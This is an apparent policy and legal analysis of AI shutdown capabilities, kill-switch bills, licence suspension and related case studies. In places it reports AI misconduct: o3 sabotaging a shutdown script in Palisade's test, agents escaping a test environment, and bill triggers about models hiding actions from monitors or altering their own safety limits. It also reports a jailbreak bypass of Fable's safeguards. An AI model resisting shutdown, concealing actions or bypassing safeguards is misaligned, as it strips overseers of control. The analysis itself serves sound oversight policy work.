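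Such a rule does not stop a model from recognising a test by its content. To detect this, evaluators need to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as the portable equipment did for cars. They could write software that looks for a particular failure, and the developer could run it on stored conversations and return only the counts, so that evaluators never read what users typed. A large gap between the two failure rates would justify examining the weights, where researchers can sometimes detect and suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. The comparison would require complete logs, so evaluation access would be much less useful if the licence did not also require logging.

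## Shutdown capability and shutdown orders

Logs and evaluations can show that a deployed model is causing harm, but they do not stop it. Proposals for an AI kill switch usually require the company to be able to stop its system and empower the government to order it to do so. Legislators could adopt either measure without the other, but without the first, a company ordered to stop its system in an emergency might have no quick way to comply.

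A duty to maintain a shutdown capability is much easier to defend in court than a government power to order a shutdown, because objections about free speech and fair hearings arise mainly when the government issues an order. The duty will probably also matter more often, since a developer can usually act before the government does. An order is useful mainly when the developer refuses to act or disputes the danger.

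### How a company stops a model

Emergency shutdown systems are already standard in heavy industry, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explained in *AI Kill Switches*. Refineries and chemical plants use them to halt a process automatically when conditions become hazardous.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop inference, the computation that produces each answer. It can also cancel customers' access, suspend a single account, switch off one ability such as running code, or send every request to an older model. None of these steps undoes what an agent has already done. If the agent has installed an ordinary program on someone else's machine, the program keeps running after the model stops. Delaying a shutdown therefore allows more actions that the shutdown won't undo. A million agents that each act once every ten seconds would take another six million actions in a minute.

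The switch also has to be out of the model's reach. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave OpenAI's o3 model some maths problems on a computer that a script would shut down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs o3 sabotaged the script, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who oppose a mandatory kill switch, imagined a worse case in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), where a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the staff. That scenario is a good reason to put the controls on a separate system with credentials that no model can read, and a weaker reason to have no controls.

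Cutting off the electricity is a poor substitute. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues thought the courts were the realistic route if a company would not act voluntarily. They also criticised current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

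### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's July 2026 bill would give both the duty and the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Regular updates would be necessary because the same computation gets cheaper over time and the bill does not set a date for the prices used.

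Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated framework for cases of credible evidence of risk, but could leave it out of the rule. Its milder measures include slowing the system, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Within 180 days of enactment, the agency would also have to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. If it used all of that time, the rule could bind companies for three months before they saw the standards.

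#### When the Secretary could give an order

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could issue an order on finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
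- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second condition requires any harm. A coding agent that hid a failed test from its monitor might meet the third, which would make the power to order a shutdown extremely broad. The main limit is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so hiding the failed test might justify suspending one account but not closing the whole service.

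In another respect the power is too narrow, because it applies only after an incident has happened. If evaluators showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the model had hidden nothing and harmed nobody, the Secretary could not give an order under this bill. A company would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is too long for an emergency power.

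A company that received an order would have to carry it out, notify users where feasible and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify this through an audit, telemetry or an inspection, and report to Congress.

#### Penalties

The Secretary could impose fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for coverage, could owe that entire amount after 25 days of disobeying an order, so the fines are large enough to matter to most developers.

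However, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within a month. The bill also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, so they might first discover a defect when they tried to obey an order. A licence condition should require regular drills and apply the grace period only to faults that the company finds and reports before an emergency.

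#### The appeal timetable

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company could then take these steps:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company must comply as soon as practicable. |
| By noon on 3 March | It may ask the Secretary to reconsider, within 48 hours of the order. |
| By 8 March | The Secretary must decide within five days of the request. Silence counts as refusal. |
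| By 30 April | The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, within 60 days of the order itself. |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider would not pause the order. The bill does not specify whether the court could pause it, but federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they review it. The bill does not require the company to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, so its lawyers would probably file on the first day.

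Treating the Secretary's silence as a refusal lets the company go to court sooner, but the company may never learn why the Secretary rejected its evidence. The bill's more serious defect is that orders never expire, so a shutdown could continue for months after the company had fixed the fault unless the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

#### Three gaps

A developer that used its models only internally would escape the bill, because a covered company must offer its technology to others. The bill would cover OpenAI and Google because of their public products. It would require such a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". That phrase could include the company's unreleased models, but the revenue test applies to the particular technology that the company sells, so a court could rule either way on whether unreleased models are included. California's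 SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was clearer. It would have required developers to be capable of a prompt full shutdown before they started training a covered model.

Downloadable weights are harder to regulate. Publishing a file for download is probably not a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them. The Secretary could consider how companies release weights when updating the definitions. Even then, the duty would have to apply to each large host of the weights separately, and it would not cover copies on private machines.

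The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Excluding simulated escapes makes sense because evaluators provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But the agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in a test, so their developer could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. Legislators could settle the question by excluding only events whose effects stay inside the test environment.

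### Who decides, and on what showing

Congress and California have been considering other ways to make the decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

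Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of the bill vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order called for experts to consider a shutoff but did not itself require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The resulting recommendations appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

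| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| Senate draft, as reported | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | The model is unsafe to release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
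| California recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to act |

According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 would probably not have met the draft's test. Politico reported that none appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Some might have justified an order under Lieu's bill, which treats a loss of control as enough.

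Anthropic's draft would also be slow to use. The Commerce Department would have to write its own detailed case even if an independent evaluator had already reported the danger, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them. Courts usually give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so the government would have a harder job than in most regulatory cases. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

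Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would bar other federal officials, state legislatures and state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. That criticism seems right for fast-moving emergencies. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that it will rewrite the wording on state law. Still, one advantage of the draft is that a judge hears both sides before anyone loses access to the model.

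The Senate proposal is impossible to judge properly without a text. The reported power concerns a model's release, so it might not let the government stop a model already in use. A further House outline, the SAFE AI Act of 19 November, would allow orders against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both this outline and California's plan for not specifying what evidence would be enough. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) likewise found it dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

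California's recommendations focus most on whether a shutdown would work. They would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they could shut those systems down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Requiring a demonstration goes considerably further than earlier ideas. The California Assembly's analysis of a draft of SB 53 described the draft's shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only", with no duty to maintain a shutdown capability.

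These recommendations are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue "real shutdown authority" with the legislature, which returns on 7 December. A state order would have effects well beyond California, because a developer might find it easier to stop a model everywhere than only for Californian users.

### Hardware licences that expire

A regulator could also rely on the chips. Under a hardware operating licence, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital permit, so the regulator can stop it by declining to renew. James Petrie set out one design in a 2024 paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing*. It works roughly as follows:

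1. The regulator issues a permit for a particular chip and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, checks the signature and records the permit in protected memory so that nobody can use it twice.
3. The chip counts down its allowance as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another permit.

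The chip does not need a constant internet connection, because someone can deliver the permit as a file. Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 chip probably already had the necessary security features and that manufacturers might add licensing through a firmware update within a year. Unless the hardware also changed, an owner could defeat the licensing by physically tampering with the chip, but that might require expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat across thousands of chips.

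Refusing to renew permits makes a poor emergency switch. If permits last 30 days and an emergency can begin at any time, the average chip will keep running for another 15 days after the regulator stops renewing. One-hour permits would stop the chips much sooner, but then a fault in the licensing system could shut down every data centre that depended on it. Petrie's basic design also has no way to identify which model a chip is running, so refusing to renew would stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous model if both ran on the same chips.

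Expiring permits are better suited to a company that ignores an order for weeks, or to chips moved to a country where the regulator has no authority. They also face strong commercial opposition. After China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security risks in its chips, Nvidia responded the next month that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, arguing that any such mechanism would help hackers. Until manufacturers can show that their design resists attack, it would be unwise to make hardware permits a condition of every deployment licence.

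### Shutdown rules in other industries

#### Algorithmic trading

Since January 2018, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires exchanges to be able to cancel a firm's orders themselves, for example when the firm is technically unable to do so or when a regulator has suspended it.

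Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and a mistake at Citigroup in London in May 2022 showed their limits. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and its algorithm sold $1.4 billion across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million for its weak controls. The cancellation stopped only the trades that had not yet happened, and shutting down an AI system similarly cannot undo what it has already done.

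In August 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Staff had to improvise a fix, and they made the losses worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. A developer that has never rehearsed a shutdown could easily make a similar mistake.

#### Rockets

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. If a failing rocket could endanger enough people, the operator must be able to end the flight, usually with explosives that break the vehicle apart. For the most dangerous phases of flight, the system used to do this must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, which means the evidence must support a failure rate of no more than about one in 1,000.

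On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's first full Starship lost several engines after launch from Texas and began to tumble. The automatic termination system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, by Elon Musk's estimate. The FAA's investigation ended in September with 63 corrective actions. SpaceX had to complete those that affected public safety and obtain a modified licence before it could fly again. On the next flight, in November, the termination system destroyed the malfunctioning upper stage.

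The destruct command had worked in April, but the explosives did not have the expected effect on SpaceX's rocket. An AI drill should therefore measure the time until the last agent stops acting, not just the time until an engineer sends the command. The case also shows why it helps to attach the duty to a licence, because the FAA could stop SpaceX from launching again until it had improved the system.

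#### Satellite images

American companies need a Commerce Department licence to photograph the Earth from space. Under rules from 2020, the government can order some licensees to temporarily limit what they photograph or distribute, for reasons of national security or foreign policy, and these licensees must be able to comply at all times. They must also give the department a contact person and a substitute. Before the 2020 rules, the government had never formally used this power. In 2001, it instead bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan for about $1.9 million a month.

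The rules exempt satellites whose images are substantially the same as those available from foreign sources, since blocking them would achieve little. A shutdown order for an AI model would also achieve little if users could switch to an equivalent model abroad. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. A British order could not stop a model on American servers, although Britain might block local access. But foreign alternatives matter less when a system is already attacking something, because stopping it helps even if a similar model exists elsewhere.

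#### Slot machines

Pennsylvania gives the government the most direct control. State law requires every casino slot machine to be linked to a central computer controlled by the Department of Revenue, which collects information in real time and can activate or disable each machine. The state does not need the casino's cooperation to switch a machine off.

That arrangement suits a slot machine because a false alarm costs the casino some revenue and wastes some of a gambler's time. It would be much riskier for a model that hospitals and banks depend on. The other industries' arrangement, in which the company operates the switch and the regulator checks that it works, is better for AI.

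### Objections to an AI kill switch

#### A target for attackers

A criminal or a foreign government that gained control of the switch could disable a model that thousands of businesses relied on. Security specialists are right to worry about this, especially if the government had its own remote connection to every developer. Lieu's bill would not create such a connection, because the Secretary would order the company to act. Developers can already stop models on their own servers, so requiring them to be able to do it reliably need not add much risk.

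Companies would still have to protect the controls. They could require two senior employees to approve a full shutdown, and confirm a government order by calling a known number. The confirmation should take minutes, because a day's delay would defeat the purpose of a shutdown order. Security is another reason to build graduated measures, since a hacker who could only return the service to last month's model would do less damage than one who could switch it off.

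#### Harm to people who depend on the model

Some customers will have no immediate substitute for a model that is shut down. If an agent is halfway through moving records between two hospital systems, stopping it instantly could leave both sets incomplete. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule on shutdown capability. It does not expressly require the Secretary to do so when ordering a shutdown, although a proportionate order presumably should take that risk into account.

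The usual reply is to start with the narrowest measure that would work. The developer could suspend the accounts involved, then the dangerous capability, and only then the whole model. This is sensible when the developer knows where the problem is. If it doesn't, a gradual response gives a fast-moving agent time to spread, so the official needs permission to skip steps. Operators of essential services should also have to keep and test a fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure. Developers have outages anyway, so much of this preparation would be useful even if the government never ordered a shutdown.

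#### Political misuse

A government could threaten to shut down a model because it disliked the model's answers or wanted something else from the company. This fear became more concrete in June 2026, when federal export controls led Anthropic to take two of its most advanced models offline. Politico, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, said the decision came out of a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Some people in the industry took the episode as evidence that officials could restrict technology on a whim.

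Requiring a judge's approval first, as Anthropic's draft does, gives the best protection against such abuse. But it takes longer, and judges know less about AI than the officials and evaluators whose findings they would have to review from scratch. Lieu's bill allows immediate action, but its broad triggers could cover a trivial incident, and the company has to obey while it appeals.

A short emergency order would be a better compromise. The official could order a stop in writing, citing a specific incident or an evaluator's finding, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already issue similar temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days. The statute should forbid orders based on the political content of a model's output and require the government to publish its reasons once the danger has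 passed. A dishonest official could still abuse this power by inventing a safety reason to take a model offline for three days, but the government would have to defend its evidence in court to extend the order.

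## Suspending or revoking a licence

A shutdown order stops a system during an emergency. Suspending a licence makes it unlawful to offer the system until the regulator allows it again, and revoking the licence ends the permission altogether. Regulators usually try milder measures first, because most licence holders will fix a fault once they know the regulator has noticed it.

### From a warning to revocation

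ATF, the federal agency for firearms and explosives, sets out a typical sequence in *Opportunity for compliance*, its rule for businesses with explosives licences. ATF must tell a licence holder why it is considering revocation. The holder then has 15 days to respond with facts, arguments or a plan to comply. ATF can skip this step if the breach was wilful or the public interest requires faster action, but it must allege one of those reasons in its notice.

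The rule closely follows section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under that section, as published in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency may suspend or revoke a licence only after giving the holder written notice of the facts and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance". These requirements do not apply if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The Act defines a licence to include permits, certificates, registrations and most other forms of permission, so an agency could not avoid section 558(c) by calling the licence something else.

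A developer whose log feed had gaps because of a software fault would therefore get time to fix the fault, while one that deleted logs on purpose might not. The safety exception is a problem for frontier AI, because a regulator could describe almost any serious breach as a threat to public safety. Congress could require the regulator to explain in writing why waiting would be dangerous, which goes a little further than ATF's rule.

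Section 558(c) also keeps a licence for a continuing activity valid until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the holder applied on time. A federal AI regulator therefore could not close a service by leaving a renewal application unanswered.

A statute can provide for penalties between a warning and a suspension, such as fines or narrower restrictions like a limit on new customers. State regulators follow state procedural law, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds both them and federal agencies.

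### When the hearing can come afterwards

Courts decide how much process a licence holder is owed with a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court upheld that procedure after weighing three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it.
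3. The government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge could recover the missed payments if he won later, and the decision depended mainly on medical reports. An AI developer is worse off on the first factor, because winning later would not bring back the customers it lost during a mistaken suspension.

The US Supreme Court applied the test to licences in *Dixon v. Love* (1977), which let Illinois revoke a truck driver's licence before a hearing. The driver's record of earlier suspensions triggered the revocation, so a hearing would have added little. The Court took the same approach to breath-test refusals in *Mackey v. Montrym*.

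*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is more useful for AI because it concerned a disputed expert finding about someone's business. On 22 June 1976, a horse trained by John Barchi ran in a harness race in New York. Two days later, an official told Barchi that a urine test had found a drug in the horse. Barchi denied knowing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported his denial. But New York presumed that a trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it, unless the trainer could show otherwise. It suspended Barchi's licence for 15 days from 10 July.

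The US Supreme Court held that New York could suspend the licence before a hearing. The state needed only probable cause, and its expert's report was enough at that stage, "although untested and not beyond error". Barchi had also received 16 days' notice and several chances to give investigators his side of the story. But New York's law set no deadline for holding a hearing after the suspension began, and it gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide. Trainers could easily serve the whole suspension before anyone tested the evidence against them. The Court found this unconstitutional, because once a suspension has begun the hearing must start and finish "without appreciable delay".

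On this reasoning, a regulator could probably suspend a deployment licence on an evaluator's written finding that a model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon. The developer could dispute the test method at a hearing, which would have to come within days because the developer of a widely used model loses customers much faster than a suspended horse trainer does. A statute could require a hearing within five days and a decision within another five, and end the suspension automatically if the regulator missed either deadline. Lieu's kill-switch bill offers reconsideration and court review, but no such hearing.

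Customers would have little say in whether a licence is suspended or revoked. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents of a nursing home had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, because the harm to them was indirect. A hospital that relied on a suspended model would probably have no right to a hearing either. If legislators want the regulator to consider such users, they will have to write that into the statute.

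### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases in federal court. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house proceedings to fine people for securities fraud. The agency had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and the fund's adviser $300,000. The majority reasoned that civil fines are meant to punish, something courts of law traditionally did, and that securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud.

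Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could endanger more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose fines. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already fined four telephone companies in 2024 for failing to protect customers' location data, which other firms bought and in some cases abused. The fines were roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The companies paid and then appealed, relying on the ruling to argue that they should have had a jury. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, while two others ruled for the FCC.

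On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the case depended on what happens if a company doesn't pay its fine. The FCC cannot collect the fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case to a jury, which need not defer to the FCC's findings. Until then no interest accrues, and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the order was not binding, so the right to a jury did not yet apply. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury but would have given the companies their money back.

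The FCC may therefore set a fine for a telephone company without a jury, but it cannot force the company to pay. The FRONTIER Act should satisfy this rule because the attorney general would have to sue to collect its fines. Lieu's bill is less certain to satisfy it. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security impose fines after offering a hearing, and a court might require a jury before the government could collect. The government could reply that *Jarkesy* covers only claims with a common-law counterpart, and that the common law imposed no duty to maintain an off switch. That argument is reasonable, but the Court warned against stretching the exception for purely regulatory claims. New York's fines for failing to register do not raise this problem because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states.

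The most important detail in *AT&T* for a licensing law may be the ban on using an unpaid fine against a company elsewhere. If a licence required its holder to pay every fine within 30 days or be suspended, a company could be suspended before any jury had considered the fine. It could then argue that *AT&T* no longer protected the scheme. It would be safer to base suspension on the underlying breach, such as missing logs, and leave the fine to the courts.

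An agency can probably suspend a licence without a jury trial, because the purpose of suspension is to protect the public rather than to collect a penalty. The agency may therefore find it legally easier to stop a company's business immediately than to collect a fine within five years, which gives an impatient regulator a reason to choose the harsher sanction.

### California suspends Cruise

California's treatment of Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, shows how quickly a suspension can work. Cruise needed permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test and deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. State rules required it to carry $5 million of insurance or similar cover, maintain a communication link with each driverless car, and report collisions during testing within ten days. The cars also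 had to record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The DMV could suspend the permits if it found the cars unsafe or if Cruise misrepresented safety information.

On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service in San Francisco around the clock. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

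On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met officials the next day. The DMV later said that it was shown video only up to the first stop, that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had let it "speak for itself" without describing the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm blamed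 poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

On 24 October the DMV suspended both driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It let Cruise continue testing with a human safety driver. The Public Utilities Commission suspended the passenger permit the same day, and two days later Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. Cruise then recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December.

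The fines came later and were small. Cruise paid the commission $112,500, and it paid the federal road-safety regulator $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay the Justice Department another $500,000. The fines totalled about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors attributed that decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause, but it did far more damage than the fines.

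The DMV had good grounds for acting before a hearing. Like the racing officials in *Barchi*, it had physical evidence, and Cruise had known for three weeks that officials were investigating. The suspension also covered only driverless operation, and passengers could switch to Waymo, a competitor. Few people could switch as easily if a regulator suspended a model built into their work software.

Cruise's case also shows a gap in the logging rule. The law required data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but the worst part of the incident came after the collision. The DMV could get the full video because Cruise had recorded more than the minimum. For AI agents, a licence should require recording to continue past the first alarm until the last agent has stopped.

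### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according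 to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves. Commerce had often sent such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in Commerce's export regulations, covers items that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those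 powers to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such access under export law, which would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had the power to control it.

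Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible, because a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replied that Lutnick had restricted the models, not particular answers. It also considered the argument that foreign laboratories could copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But Commerce's rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The critics are more convincing, at least about ordinary users. A control on the weights would have been easier to defend, but it would mostly have affected Anthropic's staff.

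Export law was poorly suited to the danger in any case. If someone could get past Fable's safeguards, an American criminal could do it as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the American would still have had access under the order.

#### Two accounts of the facts

Both sides agree that the dispute began when researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that the export control was a last resort after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

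Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that mainly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The government had provided only verbal evidence, and the flaws were minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

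More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. This evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, although much of it comes from the company. It does not establish whether officials first gave Anthropic a fair chance to fix the problem. If they did, they had already done much of what section 558(c) would normally require.

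#### The easing and the withdrawal

Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos, but kept the restriction on Fable. The letter cited "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

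On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day after 18 days offline. Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary standard for the industry. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless coding requests more often.

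Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". These commitments, which include evaluation access and incident reporting, therefore work much like licence conditions. But no statute defines them, the full terms are not public, and Commerce alone decides whether Anthropic has broken them. They also bind only Anthropic. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners that same month, after a separate government request.

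### What process was missing

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about most of the missing steps. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the evidence and for the standard Commerce had applied. They also asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond, and who could lift the restriction and on what criteria. Two of the signatories, Obernolte and Lieu, introduced their own AI bills the following month.

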